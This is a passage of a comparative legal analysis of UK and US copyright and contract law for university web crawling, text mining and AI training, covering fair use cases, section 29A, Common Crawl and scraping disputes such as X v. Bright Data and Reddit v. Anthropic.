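The best precedent on accidental copying is *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), in which a publisher of nude photographs sued over Google's image search. Other websites had posted its pictures without permission, and Google's crawler had copied them to make thumbnails. The Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were probably fair use. It rejected the argument that copying from infringing websites ruled out fair use, because Google's search engine "only incidentally indexes infringing websites".

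That reasoning should protect a university crawl of general news and blogs better than a crawl of a site known for piracy. It weakens once the researchers learn that they have copied pirated material. If the Boston partners discover that one of their 300 sites only reposts paywalled articles, they should remove it from the corpus. Keeping it would make their position more like Anthropic's than Google's, and they can probably get the same articles through their library.

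American law is more flexible than section 29A about the source of a copy. Section 29A's exception doesn't cover a copy made without lawful access, whereas US judges, at least those who agree with Chhabria, treat an unlawful source as one consideration among several.

### The Copyright Office's view of research

In its report on AI training, which appeared a few weeks before *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training will be fair use and some will not. It described a spectrum from non-commercial research or analysis whose outputs do not reproduce parts of the works, which it considered likely to be fair, to copying from pirate sources to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available, which it considered unlikely to be fair.

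The Boston partners' study almost exactly fits the Office's description of the uses most likely to be fair. But a university that releases a model able to reproduce news articles meets only one of the two conditions in that description.

The report also explains why *HathiTrust* may support a fair use defence less strongly for training a generative model than for counting words. The Office rejected AI companies' argument that training is "non-expressive" because it extracts only statistics, as a search index does. It reasoned that a language model learns how writers choose and arrange words, which is the part of a work that copyright protects, and then uses that knowledge to produce more writing. A program that counts references to migrants does not use the prose in this way.

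The Office accepted the dilution theory, although it admitted that the theory was untested. It treated the knowing use of pirated data as a reason against fair use but not a conclusive one, a position between Alsup's and Chhabria's. It would also count lost licence fees as harm where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. Bibas counted harm to such a market in his *Ross* ruling, but Alsup and Chhabria refused to. If the Office and Bibas are right, fair use could shrink as publishers sell more licences, and a crawl that was fair in 2020 might be harder to defend today.

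Judges do not have to follow the report, but they can adopt its reasoning if they find it persuasive.

### How far the rulings reach a university

None of these rulings involved a university sued for crawling the web. The universities in *HathiTrust* come closest, but they had scanned books from their own libraries, not copied other people's websites. Google ran a crawler in *Perfect 10*, but as a search company. Every defendant in the AI training cases was a business. Rulings from the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits also don't bind courts in Boston, which is in the First Circuit.

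The reasoning still applies well to a project that crawls public pages, analyses them privately and publishes statistics. The project's purpose differs from that of the original pages at least as much as in *HathiTrust*, the public sees no more of the text, and a nonprofit university has a stronger claim under the first factor than Google had. The main difference is that a library had lawfully acquired the books it scanned, while a crawler copies pages that a publisher only put up for reading. *Perfect 10* suggests that this difference matters little for an open page.

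Training a classifier on those pages is also probably fair, and *Ross* should not change that if the classifier does something the newspapers do not. Copying somebody else's labels is riskier. Suppose a company sells a database in which its analysts describe, in a sentence or two, how each news article treats migrants. If the Boston partners scraped those descriptions to train a free tool that did the same work, they would be doing roughly what ROSS did. Their nonprofit status would help on the first factor, but the company could still lose its customers.

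A university that trains a generative model can cite *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but both are trial court decisions, and neither offers much support for a fair use defence if the model competes with its sources. Releasing the model for free would not remove the risk, because a free substitute can reduce a newspaper's sales as much as a paid one.

Fair use differs most from the UK exception on sharing the corpus. Section 29A forbids the Leeds group to give its copies to anyone else without permission, but the American universities in *HathiTrust* pooled theirs. The Boston partners have a good argument for giving the articles, under the same restrictions, to a named scholar who wants to check their results. Posting full articles publicly would be hard to defend, because it would provide the substitute for the originals that the judges in *HathiTrust* and *Google* were careful to rule out.

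A university also risks lower damages than a company if its copying turns out not to be fair use. A US court can award up to $30,000 for each infringed work that the owner registered in time, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of actual loss. But section 504 of the Copyright Act requires the court to cancel these awards if a nonprofit university, or an employee doing her job, copied the work with reasonable grounds for believing that this was fair use. This protection covers making copies but not distributing them, and the owner can still claim actual losses or seek an order that the university stop using the corpus.

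## Where non-commercial research ends

Both countries treat research more generously when it is non-commercial. In the UK, section 29A does not cover a project with a commercial purpose. US courts treat commercial purpose as one consideration within the first fair use factor, so a company can still win on other grounds. If a software company pays half the cost of a university study, the study's crawl could be unlawful in the UK but lawful in the US.

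### The UK test

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act does not define "non-commercial", and the Intellectual Property Office's guidance on mining uses the word without explaining it. The most useful official text is the preamble to the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which the UK followed when it limited its research exceptions. Under the preamble, whether research is non-commercial depends on the activity itself, and an organisation's structure and funding "are not the decisive factors". So a university can do commercial research, and a company can in principle do non-commercial research.

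A court might interpret "non-commercial" strictly. In a 2007 English case, the wind-turbine company Green Amps had used Ordnance Survey maps that it got through an academic mapping service. It relied on the older fair dealing exception for non-commercial research, and lost. Lawyers usually cite the case for a wide test of commercial research, under which research is commercial if the researcher contemplates or intends, at the time, that somebody will eventually use it for a purpose with some commercial value.

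Taken literally, that test would make most useful research commercial. Any competent academic could foresee, for example, that a study of how newspapers portray migrants might one day help an advertising agency. It makes more sense to ask what the researchers and their backers plan to do with the results. Green Amps was a company doing research for its own business, so the court did not need to consider a professor whose findings anyone may use. No court seems to have applied the test to section 29A.

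Anyone relying on an exception has to prove that it applies, so the paperwork matters. A publisher's lawyers would ask for the grant application, the sponsorship contract and any emails to the university's commercialisation office. British universities encourage academics to describe the economic benefits of their work, and a general hope that industry will gain from it should not harm the researcher's case. An application that names a product and its likely customers is much more damaging.

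Publishing a study in a subscription journal should not make the study commercial, even though the publisher makes money by selling the article. The exception in section 29A depends on why the researcher copied the newspapers.

### Industry funding

The Leeds group might accept £200,000 from a media-monitoring company towards its study. Under one version of the contract, the group chooses the questions and publishes the results for everyone at the same time, and the company gets its name in the acknowledgements. The copying looks non-commercial, because the company's motive for funding the study is not the purpose of the copying.

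In another version, the company chooses which newspapers to cover, sees the results six months early and has an exclusive option to license the classifier. The academics may be just as interested in migration, but the project now also serves the company's product, so it fails section 29A's sole-purpose condition.

Most agreements fall somewhere between the two. A sponsor's right to check a draft for its own confidential information before publication seems harmless. An option over patents is harder to reconcile with a non-commercial purpose, even if nobody expects to use it. Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, a government-backed scheme in which a university helps a business with the business's own project, will usually be commercial, although public money pays for part of the work.

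The safest arrangement is for the university to crawl for its study under section 29A and for the company to buy licences for whatever it needs to build its product. They can share ideas, code and published results, but the company cannot use the university's copies for its product.

### Spin-outs and changes of plan

A spin-out is a company that a university sets up to sell something its researchers developed. If the founders were already talking to investors when the crawling began, a court could find that the copying was never solely for non-commercial research. If they first thought of starting a company two years later, the original copies remain lawful, but the company cannot have or use them.

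If the High Court's reasoning in *Getty* survives the appeal, the university can sell its spin-out a trained classifier that contains no copies of the articles, even though it could not have sold the articles themselves. The company will have a legal problem when it needs to retrain the classifier on newer articles, because it will then be copying for a business.

Running the classifier raises the same problem. The company would have to copy yesterday's newspapers to label them for a client. Labelling the articles in the university's old corpus for a client would mean using research copies for a commercial purpose, which section 29A also forbids. Selling a table of labels that the group produced during its original study is safer under copyright law, since the table contains none of the newspapers' text.

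Investors will ask about all this before they put money in. It takes little effort to keep a dated record of why the group copied the articles and when anyone first suggested a company, but such a record is very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Charities and company researchers

Charities can do commercial research, although they often assume that everything they do is non-commercial. A housing charity that crawls rental adverts to find out whether landlords turn away benefit claimants, and publishes a free report, is doing non-commercial research. If it used the same method to sell rent forecasts to letting agents, the research would be commercial because the charity copied the adverts in order to sell something, even if it spent all the profit on shelters.

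Researchers inside companies are assumed to be working for a commercial purpose. An employee of a drugs company might mine medical papers to study how journals report side effects, with no product in view and an agreement to publish whatever she finds. Section 29A does not exclude her just because she works for a company. But a company rarely pays for research that it expects to bring no benefit, so a court would probably want good evidence that her purpose was non-commercial.

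### Models that anyone may use

A company can use an openly released model in a commercial product without the model's makers earning anything. The Leeds group might publish its classifier so that other scholars can check the results, and find a year later that a public relations agency has built it into a paid service. The better view is that the group's copying was still non-commercial. Companies also use what they learn from published papers, and few people would say that this makes the research commercial.

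That argument is weaker if the purpose of the release was business use. A start-up that pays a university to train a model and publish it for free, so that the start-up can download it, has indirectly commissioned a product.

Some universities release models under licences that forbid commercial use. Such a licence is helpful evidence of the group's purpose, but it is not conclusive and the exception does not require one. One drawback is that a hospital working with a private supplier, or a journalist at a commercial newspaper, may decide that the licence bars them from using the model.

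### Commercial use in American law

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act directs courts to consider whether a use "is of a commercial nature or is for nonprofit educational purposes". In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a case about a magazine that printed extracts from a president's unpublished memoirs, the Supreme Court explained that the issue is whether the user stands to profit from exploiting the work without paying the customary price, not whether money is the user's only motive. In *Campbell*, the Court added that commerciality matters less as a use becomes more transformative, which is how Google could win its book-scanning case despite being a large company.

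*Texaco* remains the main appeal ruling on research inside a business. Publishers sued Texaco, an oil company, in 1985 over photocopying by its several hundred scientists. To keep the trial manageable, both sides agreed to examine one scientist picked at random, Donald Chickering. He had eight photocopies from the *Journal of Catalysis*, most of which he had not yet used.

The trial judge, Pierre Leval, ruled against Texaco, and the Second Circuit agreed by two votes to one. But the majority thought he had put too much weight on the company's pursuit of profit, because Texaco did not sell the photocopies and any profit from Chickering's research was only remotely connected to the copying. They still took into account that Texaco gained at least an indirect economic advantage, but Chickering's reason for copying and the lost licence fees mattered more to their decision.

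Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He regarded photocopying as an ordinary step in scientific research, which the statute names as a purpose that can be fair, and doubted that journals lost much by it. The majority said it was ruling only on systematic copying by an institution, not on an individual copying an article for her own research. Texaco settled in 1995, before the Supreme Court decided whether to hear the case.

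The ruling does not prevent companies from mining text. If Texaco had run software over a million articles to find chemicals that often appear together, its purpose would have differed from an ordinary reader's, and its position would have been much closer to Google's. A company that crawls journals so its staff can read them without subscriptions is in Chickering's position.

A non-commercial purpose does not guarantee a successful fair use defense. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a non-profit library had scanned printed books and lent the scans free online. The Second Circuit accepted that this was non-commercial but held that it was not fair use, because the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' ebooks.

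The First Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in Boston, reads "commercial" broadly. In *Society of the Holy Transfiguration Monastery v. Gregory* (2012), an archbishop had posted a monastery's translations of religious texts on a free website. The court held that profit need not mean money, and that he stood to gain recognition in his religious community. Academics also work for recognition, so a publisher could make the same argument against a professor who posts other people's articles online. The argument would matter far less if the professor published only statistics.

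The Boston partners can therefore take a company's money with less legal risk than the Leeds group. Giving a sponsor early access to the results makes the first fair-use factor slightly less favourable to the partners, but the analysis is just as transformative and the newspapers lose no additional sales.

### The "data laundering" dispute

The harder cases involve two organisations, one that collects data for research and another that builds a product on it. Andy Baio, an American technologist, popularised the term "data laundering" for this practice in a 2022 blog post, *AI Data Laundering*. One of his examples was WebVid, a collection of over ten million captioned video clips that Oxford University researchers gathered from the stock-footage agency Shutterstock for academic use. Meta then used it to train Make-A-Video, which generates video from text. Baio complained that companies can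 avoid accountability for data collection by leaving it to non-commercial bodies.

LAION, a German non-profit association, has attracted the same criticism. It built its largest dataset, of nearly six billion image links and captions, with support from Stability AI among others, and Stability used part of it to train Stable Diffusion. In *Kneschke v. LAION* (2024), a Hamburg court held that Germany's research exception covered LAION's copying of a photographer's picture to check its caption, even though companies could also use the free dataset. A higher court in Hamburg dismissed the photographer's appeal in December 2025. The UK government reads the rulings to mean that the EU's general mining exception, which lets owners opt out, can also cover the copying needed to assemble a dataset.

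A British court might be less favourable to LAION. If LAION had done the same work in the UK, it would not have breached section 29A's ban on transferring copies, because it published links and deleted the images. But it knew that companies would use the dataset, and one of them, Stability, had helped to pay for it. That could be enough to make the research commercial on the wide reading of *Green Amps*, though LAION would have a respectable case on the narrower reading if Stability had not directed the work.

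AI companies have tried to benefit from the non-profit status of data collectors. Law360's *AI models link to nonprofit data raises fair use question* reports that the companies told American courts and the US Copyright Office that the non-profits' collecting was fair use, because it was for academic research and the data was free. That may be right, but it does not follow that the companies' own copying is fair, since each company downloads the works again for its own purposes.

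In the United States, the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996). A copy shop sold packs of extracts that professors had assigned to their students, and it argued that the students' purpose was educational. The court said the relevant use was the shop's, which was to sell copies.

In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office similarly considers whether the use furthers a commercial purpose, not whether the organisation is formally a non-profit. A dataset's academic origins therefore do not protect a company that uses it, and a university laboratory's own copying may count as commercial if a company commissioned the data collection.

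The accusation of laundering describes what happens in practice better than it describes the law, because passing a copy through a university does not make it lawful for a company in either country. A photographer who finds her work in a dataset can sue the non-profit, but it has little money and a good argument that it was doing research. She can instead sue the company if she can prove that it used her picture, which can be hard because AI developers often disclose little about their training data.

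Defenders of shared datasets reply that restricting them would favour the largest companies. Common Crawl (2024), whose archive is the best-known example, told the UK government that it lets people study the web without paying for their own crawl, and that more than 10,000 academic papers have cited it. Public data also lets laboratories check each other's results. If non-profits could not release any dataset that a company might find useful, academics would lose these benefits, while firms with their own crawlers would be largely unaffected. This seems a good reason to keep shared datasets, but it is a weak reason to excuse companies from paying for the material they take from them.

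### Common Crawl

The technology entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in the US in 2007, and his family's foundation provided nearly all its funding for more than fifteen years. Rich Skrenta, who also comes from the search business, now runs it. Its archive holds about ten petabytes and grows by three to five billion pages a month. Common Crawl says the archive supplies an estimated 70–90% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data of nearly all large language models.

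Elbaz relied on fair use when he explained the project in 2012. In an interview quoted in The Atlantic's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry’s Dirty Work*, he said that Common Crawl had to make sure people used the archive "in the right way". Common Crawl argues more broadly in its submission to the UK government that copyright has never controlled reading, that mining is reading by machine, and that a copy made during mining should not matter if the final output contains no protected expression.

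It also calls for the law to protect the archive and make whoever uses the data responsible for that use. An owner's objection to AI training would then bind the AI developer but wouldn't stop Common Crawl from collecting the page. This fits the American practice of judging each use separately, but publishers would have to police thousands of users instead of one archive.

In November 2025, after an investigation, The Atlantic accused Common Crawl of giving AI companies a way around paywalls on journalism and of misleading publishers who asked it to remove their work. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the archive holds millions of paywalled articles, and the companies able to train on them include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

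In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied both accusations on the day they appeared. He wrote that Common Crawl never logs in to a site or uses any method designed to evade restrictions. Both accounts of the paywalls can be true, because many news sites send the whole article to every visitor and then run a script in the browser that hides it from people who have not paid. A crawler that does not run the script receives the full text without breaking in.

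In his reply, Skrenta concedes much of the factual complaint about removals. Common Crawl stores pages in a fixed archive format, and he says it cannot edit the files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher objects, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. He calls this standard practice in web archiving, and notes that a search showing "no captures" reflects the index, not what the archive still stores. Publishers who took that result to mean their articles were gone were mistaken, but they understandably felt misled.

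Skrenta also says that AI companies' donations cover a small part of the organisation's costs and that no donor controls what it collects. Under UK law, that would help to show a non-commercial purpose. Section 29A still would not protect the archive, because it forbids transfers such as giving the pages to everyone.

No American court seems to have decided whether Common Crawl's archive is fair use. Common Crawl can cite *HathiTrust* and *Google*, but neither of those projects let the public download complete works. The Internet Archive did let people read whole books, and it lost its fair-use case despite being a non-profit. Common Crawl's best argument is that it takes few readers away from the original sites, because almost nobody uses its huge, awkward files to read the news. That argument is more convincing for a page that is still free to read than for one behind a paywall.

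When the Leeds group downloads part of the archive, it makes its own copies and can rely on section 29A for them if its own research is non-commercial. The exception is the paywalled articles, which the group may have no lawful access to unless its library subscribes.

### Attempts to move the line in the UK

The UK government has proposed twice since 2022 to let companies mine copyright works without permission. The 2022 plan, since abandoned, would have removed the distinction between commercial and non-commercial mining. In December 2024 the government proposed a compromise modelled on EU law, which would let anyone mine a work for any purpose unless its owner had opted out in a machine-readable form. It presented this as its preferred of four options.

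The consultation closed in February 2025 with 11,520 responses. 81% preferred stronger copyright with licences in every case, 10% preferred no change and 3% preferred the government's proposal. Many people sent template letters from campaigns, so the figures reflect how well the creative industries had organised rather than what the public thinks. Still, the proposal had little support from any group. Creators said they could not realistically opt out every copy of every work. Several AI developers thought opting out could be made easy, but that the exception would then achieve very little.

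In its statutory report of March 2026, the UK government dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred approach and declined to pursue an exception without an opt-out. It said it would gather evidence on alternatives. The most popular alternative among respondents was a "focused exception" for particular uses, such as science and research, or public-interest work like finding harmful content online.

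The government offered only an illustration of how this might work. The exception could allow copying to build or use a model as an analytical tool, but not for a model that writes music in competition with the musicians whose work it was trained on. It could cover a scientist who adapts an existing model to a collection of research papers, even if new commercial applications followed. It would be unlikely to cover training general-purpose models or services that summarise the news.

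Under an exception like this, legality would depend less on whether research is commercial and more on whether the result competes with the works. That would bring UK law closer to the fourth fair use factor and settle many of the hard cases about sponsors and spin-outs. But researchers could lose some of their protection from restrictive contract terms. The government suggested that the exception might define lawful access so that owners can manage it through contracts and technical tools, which could revive some of the terms that section 29A now overrides.

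The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance asked the government to widen section 29A from non-commercial research to a "broader research purpose" that includes knowledge transfer, partnerships between public bodies and companies, peer review and the checking of results. It argued that research no longer divides neatly into academic and commercial projects. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, argued that anyone who has lawfully acquired a work should have the same right to analyse it by machine as by eye.

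Publishers worry that models trained for non-commercial research will later be used commercially. RELX, which publishes academic journals and sells analytical tools, asked for guidance stating that anyone who commercialises a model trained under section 29A must first license the works from their owners. This would prevent a company from avoiding licence fees by having a university train its model. But it would be odd to issue this rule as guidance, because it seems to go further than the Act, which arguably does not restrict a model that has kept no copies of the works.

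CREATe, the Glasgow research centre, proposed that research and development be free until a product enters the market. From then on, the developer would need licences and have to disclose its sources. This might satisfy both sides, because companies could experiment freely and publishers would be paid for the products that succeed. However, a developer that has already trained its model cannot easily remove one publisher's articles, so each publisher could hold out for a high fee just before launch.

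The government has not chosen between these positions. The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* describes the effect of the present mining rules on the economy as uncertain, but says they may limit growth. In May 2026, ministers told a House of Lords committee that they had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. They gave much the same answer in August to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for AI companies to disclose their training data.

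After a reorganisation of Whitehall, it was no longer clear by October which minister and department led on AI and copyright. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, put the question to the creative industries minister in a letter of 13 October and asked for a reply by 30 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Her other questions were about digital replicas of artists, the labelling of AI content, licensing and creators' control over their work, and none mentioned research. The government appears not to have proposed a change to section 29A between the letter and early December.

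## Terms of service: when they bind a researcher

Most large websites publish terms of service that forbid scraping, and few make an exception for universities. The social network X, for example, bans scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent. The legal effect of such a ban depends first on whether the researcher has made a contract with the website.

### Clicked terms and posted terms in England

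A contract in English law needs an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side and an intention to be legally bound. Someone who ticks a box or opens an account has accepted the terms, whether or not she read them, though a harsh term needs more prominent notice. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), a lottery player who thought she had won £1 million argued that the operator's online terms did not bind her. The Court of Appeal held that they did, because she had clicked to accept them and had a reasonable chance to read them, and because the terms that mattered were neither unusual nor onerous.

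Terms that a website merely posts are harder to enforce. The nearest Supreme Court decision, *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), concerned a driver who overstayed at a retail park where large signs announced an £85 charge. He had accepted the terms on the signs by parking there. A website's owner could argue that a researcher who crawls a site with a prominent notice accepts its terms in the same way. But a small link at the foot of a page is more like the ticket in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), which a machine issued after the driver had committed himself to entering the car park. The Court of Appeal held that the conditions came too late to bind him.

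A researcher can argue that she never agreed to a site's terms because her crawler's first request reached the server before anyone had seen them. That argument is much weaker if she then reads the terms and sends another 10,000 requests. She could still argue that she never accepted an offer, because the site gives its pages to everybody and she promised nothing in return. The terms would then be only a notice that limits the site's permission. She might infringe copyright by exceeding that permission, but she would not owe damages for breach of contract.

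No reported English judgment seems to decide whether a website's posted terms bind a crawler's operator who knew of them but never accepted them. A court would probably be more willing to find a contract if the notice was conspicuous and the operator kept crawling after reading it.

Whom the terms bind also depends on who accepts them. An employee who opens an account for a university project may bind the university if she has authority to do so. A doctoral student using a personal account probably binds only herself, so the platform would have to sue her rather than the university.

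### Knowledge of the terms in the United States

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (May 2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out when a website's terms bind a visitor in California. If she does not actually know of the terms, they bind her only if the notice was reasonably conspicuous and she did something that clearly showed agreement, such as clicking a button. Courts have consistently enforced terms against visitors who did know of them, even without a click.

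Bright Data scrapes websites and sells the data and scraping tools. By 2016, it had opened an account on X, then called Twitter, and accepted the terms. It argued that it had ended the contract by later closing the account. Judge William Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, thought this made no difference because Bright Data was a sophisticated business that knew exactly what the terms said and had carried on scraping.

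The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *Register.com v. Verio*, where the terms appeared only after the results of each query. Verio might not have been bound the first time, but it sent queries every day and knew the terms.

This puts careful researchers at a disadvantage. A Boston partner who reads 300 sets of terms for an ethics application has the knowledge that makes them binding, while a careless colleague may not. But not reading the terms is not a reliable defence, because a website can notify the researcher of them by letter.

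Even a binding contract forbids only what its words cover. Meta also sued Bright Data over data from Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024, Judge Chen ruled for Bright Data without a trial, in *Order Denying Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. Proskauer, the firm that represented Bright Data, says the ruling held that Meta's terms do not prohibit scraping public data while logged out. The judge read the terms as governing people's use of their accounts, and Meta had no adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in.

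Meta then dropped the case and waived its right to appeal. *Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes this as even more surprising than the ruling. The ruling helps a researcher who collects public pages without logging in, but only where the site's terms are worded like Meta's. X's terms are written to cover anyone who views the site, with or without an account, so the ruling offers little guidance on them.

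### What section 29A(5) makes unenforceable

Even if a ban on scraping binds the Leeds group, the contract override rule in section 29A(5) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* may make it unenforceable. The rule applies to a contract term to the extent that it purports to prevent or restrict the making of a copy that section 29A allows.

The words "to the extent" leave the rest of the term in force. A general ban on scraping still binds a marketing agency, and it would bind the Leeds group too if they scraped for a sponsor's product. The subsection also protects only "the making of a copy", so its effect depends on what a term restricts. No court seems to have interpreted the subsection, but its wording suggests the following answers for a group whose copying meets the section's conditions.

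| Term | Can the website enforce it against the Leeds group? |
|---|---|
| No scraping or data mining | No |
| Mining only with written permission or for an extra fee | No |
| No more than one request a second | Probably, because this protects the server |
| No more than 100 articles a month | Doubtful |
| One account per person, in a real name | Yes |
| No sharing of passwords | Yes |
| Delete all copies after 30 days | Uncertain, because this restricts keeping copies |
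| No sharing of the text | Yes, and section 29A forbids it anyway |
| Show us your findings before you publish | Yes, as far as section 29A is concerned |

The monthly limit of 100 articles is doubtful because it works as a ban. At that rate, copying an archive of half a million articles would take more than 400 years. The government's guidance lets publishers take reasonable steps to protect their networks, but a publisher would struggle to show that this limit was needed to protect its network.

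A term requiring researchers to use the site's official data channel is harder to classify. If the channel supplies the same material free, the term affects only how they collect it. If access costs $500,000 a year, as Brown and colleagues estimated for Twitter, the term restricts copying much as a fee for mining would.

Websites can lawfully leave an unenforceable term in place. A publisher could not sue the university for breaking it, or rely on the breach to cancel a paid subscription. But many platforms reserve a separate right to close a free account at any time and for any reason, and subsection (5) does not clearly remove that right.

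### Conditions on access

A website's operator might try to avoid subsection (5) by rewriting the ban as a condition of access, such as "You may read this site only if you do not crawl it." The operator could then argue that a researcher who broke the condition had no lawful access and so could not rely on the exception.

This argument would probably fail, because any publisher could redraft its ban in the same way and the subsection would then have no effect. The wording also counts against it, since section 29A applies to "a person" who has lawful access, and a researcher who may read an article in her browser has that access even if the site's terms exclude her software.

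Once a website closes a researcher's account, she has no right to read the pages behind the log-in. Section 29A then does not cover further copies of those pages, and it no longer overrides contract terms that forbid her to make them. Her earlier copies stay lawful. A platform that objects to academic scraping may therefore gain more by closing accounts than by suing over its terms.

### Terms governed by foreign law

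Platforms often choose the law of an American state or of Ireland to govern their terms. Section 29A does not specify whether it overrides terms in such a contract. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 has an express rule against choosing foreign law to evade it, so a platform could argue that Parliament would have included a similar rule in section 29A if it had wanted one.

The Leeds group could reply that subsection (5) refers to "a contract" without qualification, and that the subsection determines what people may copy in the UK. English judges can apply an especially important rule of English law to a contract governed by foreign law, but none seems to have decided whether subsection (5) is such a rule. The group's position is stronger against a British publisher, because if everything else about the contract is British, choosing foreign law does not displace British rules that the parties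 could not have excluded.

A Texas court would have less reason to apply a British statute. If the university had agreed to that court's jurisdiction by clicking to accept the terms, and lost there, an English court would ordinarily enforce an award of damages without rehearing the dispute.

### Data without copyright or database right

The override rule depends on copyright, so *Ryanair v PR Aviation* matters to anyone collecting facts. Visitors to Ryanair's website had to tick a box accepting its terms, which banned automated extraction for commercial purposes unless the airline had granted a licence. PR Aviation collected the fares anyway and took a commission on bookings.

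PR Aviation claimed the rights that lawful users of a protected database keep regardless of contract, such as the right to take insubstantial parts. The Court of Justice rejected the claim because those rights only limit the protection granted by the EU's database directive, and Ryanair's data had no such protection.

Suppose the Leeds group wants bus times. A bus company creates its own timetable, so it probably has no database right in the timetable, and copyright may not protect the list of times either. If neither right applies, the company's terms could forbid copying even a few entries. A job portal with a database right could not forbid that in its terms.

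The group's one good answer is that its crawler saves whole web pages. A page with written text or photographs contains copyright works, so subsection (5) makes a ban on copying that page for research unenforceable. This argument does not apply to a feed containing only departure times, or to a term against republishing the times.

A researcher who goes beyond the terms of a licence can also infringe the database right. In *77m v Ordnance Survey* (2019), the company 77m had built a commercial database of the locations of British addresses, partly from public bodies' data that drew on Ordnance Survey's maps and records. 77m argued that its licences covered this use, but Mr Justice Birss found that some of it went beyond them and infringed Ordnance Survey's database right.

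A licence for "internal use only" is a permission, so the owner can sue for infringement when somebody exceeds it, without proving a breach of contract. A researcher who downloads an official dataset under such a licence should take the limit seriously, because section 29A does not override terms that protect a database right.

### Preemption and *X Corp. v. Bright Data*

No American statute makes terms of service unenforceable on the ground that a researcher is copying for analysis. The nearest equivalent for the Boston partners is preemption. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the state-law right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A claim survives if proving it requires an "extra element" that makes it different in nature from a copyright claim.

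Many courts treat the defendant's promise as that extra element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the leading example, a man bought telephone listings on CD-ROM and put them online, although the licence limited him to non-commercial use. The listings were facts that anyone could copy under *Feist*. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. The result closely resembles *Ryanair*. The Second Circuit has been less favourable to websites. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), it held that copyright law preempted a lyrics site's claim that Google had broken the site's terms by copying transcriptions.

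In *Bright Data*, Alsup relied instead on conflict preemption, a constitutional doctrine under which state law gives way if it obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. X's users keep the copyright in their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X use the posts but gives it no right to stop others from using them. X was trying to get that right through its terms. Alsup suggested that X had not taken exclusive rights from its users because doing so would jeopardise its legal immunity for what they post.

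He found that X's claims over scraping and selling data conflicted with the Copyright Act in three ways:

- They took away the users' right to decide who may copy their posts.
- They would eliminate fair use, because anyone who wanted to copy a post would need X's permission and have to pay for it.
- They restricted material that Congress had left free, such as user names, likes and very short comments.

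Alsup added that a claim to protect users' privacy might survive, but he did not believe X was trying to protect privacy, since it sold the same data itself. He dismissed X's second set of claims, about access to its computers, because X had alleged no real harm.

X tried again with more detailed allegations, and in November Alsup (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, let the access claims go ahead, including breach of contract and the trespass claim he had dismissed in May. X now alleged that scrapers made up 3–5% of its overall traffic but 99% of requests to some parts of the site, and that it spent more than $100 million a year on extra server capacity as a result. The claims about copying remained preempted. The companies reached a settlement in principle by June 2025 (Eslinger, 2025, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*), so no appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

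Alsup's approach is unusual. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) describes it as arguably a significant departure from years of rulings based on the extra-element test. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, welcomes the decision for addressing the right question at last, but counts it among the very few that use conflict preemption in this way.

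Alsup's reasoning best protects researchers who collect users' posts from a social network. A newspaper usually owns its articles or has exclusive rights in them, so the first of his three objections would not apply to its terms, though the point about fair use still would. He also distinguished standard terms imposed on millions of people from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. A university library that signs a subscription forbidding text mining has made a contract of the negotiated kind. That promise probably binds a university in Boston, but section 29A(5) makes it unenforceable against non-commercial research at a university in Leeds.

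### What *Reddit v. Anthropic* decided

In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson, a colleague of Alsup's, reached a result more favourable to websites in Reddit's case against Anthropic. Reddit had sued in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic scraped users' posts to train its Claude models. It claimed breach of contract, trespass and three other wrongs under state law, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were copyright claims in substance. Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court.

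Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) dates Thompson's order to 28 March, with entry on the court's record two days later. On the user agreement, the order states that "Anthropic and Reddit are contractually bound" and holds that the agreement imposes duties that copyright law does not. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), Thompson pointed to the agreement's limits on methods of access and its ban on conduct that impairs Reddit's systems. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) adds its restriction on scraping for commercial use. She found that these duties supplied the extra element, so section 301 did not preempt the contract claim.

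The order did not decide whether Anthropic broke the agreement or owes Reddit anything. As Rijo explains, its statement that the agreement binds Anthropic rests on allegations that Anthropic had not yet answered, so it is not a finding of fact. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". The procedural rules also favoured Reddit, because a federal judge must send a case back to state court if there is any doubt that it belongs in federal court.

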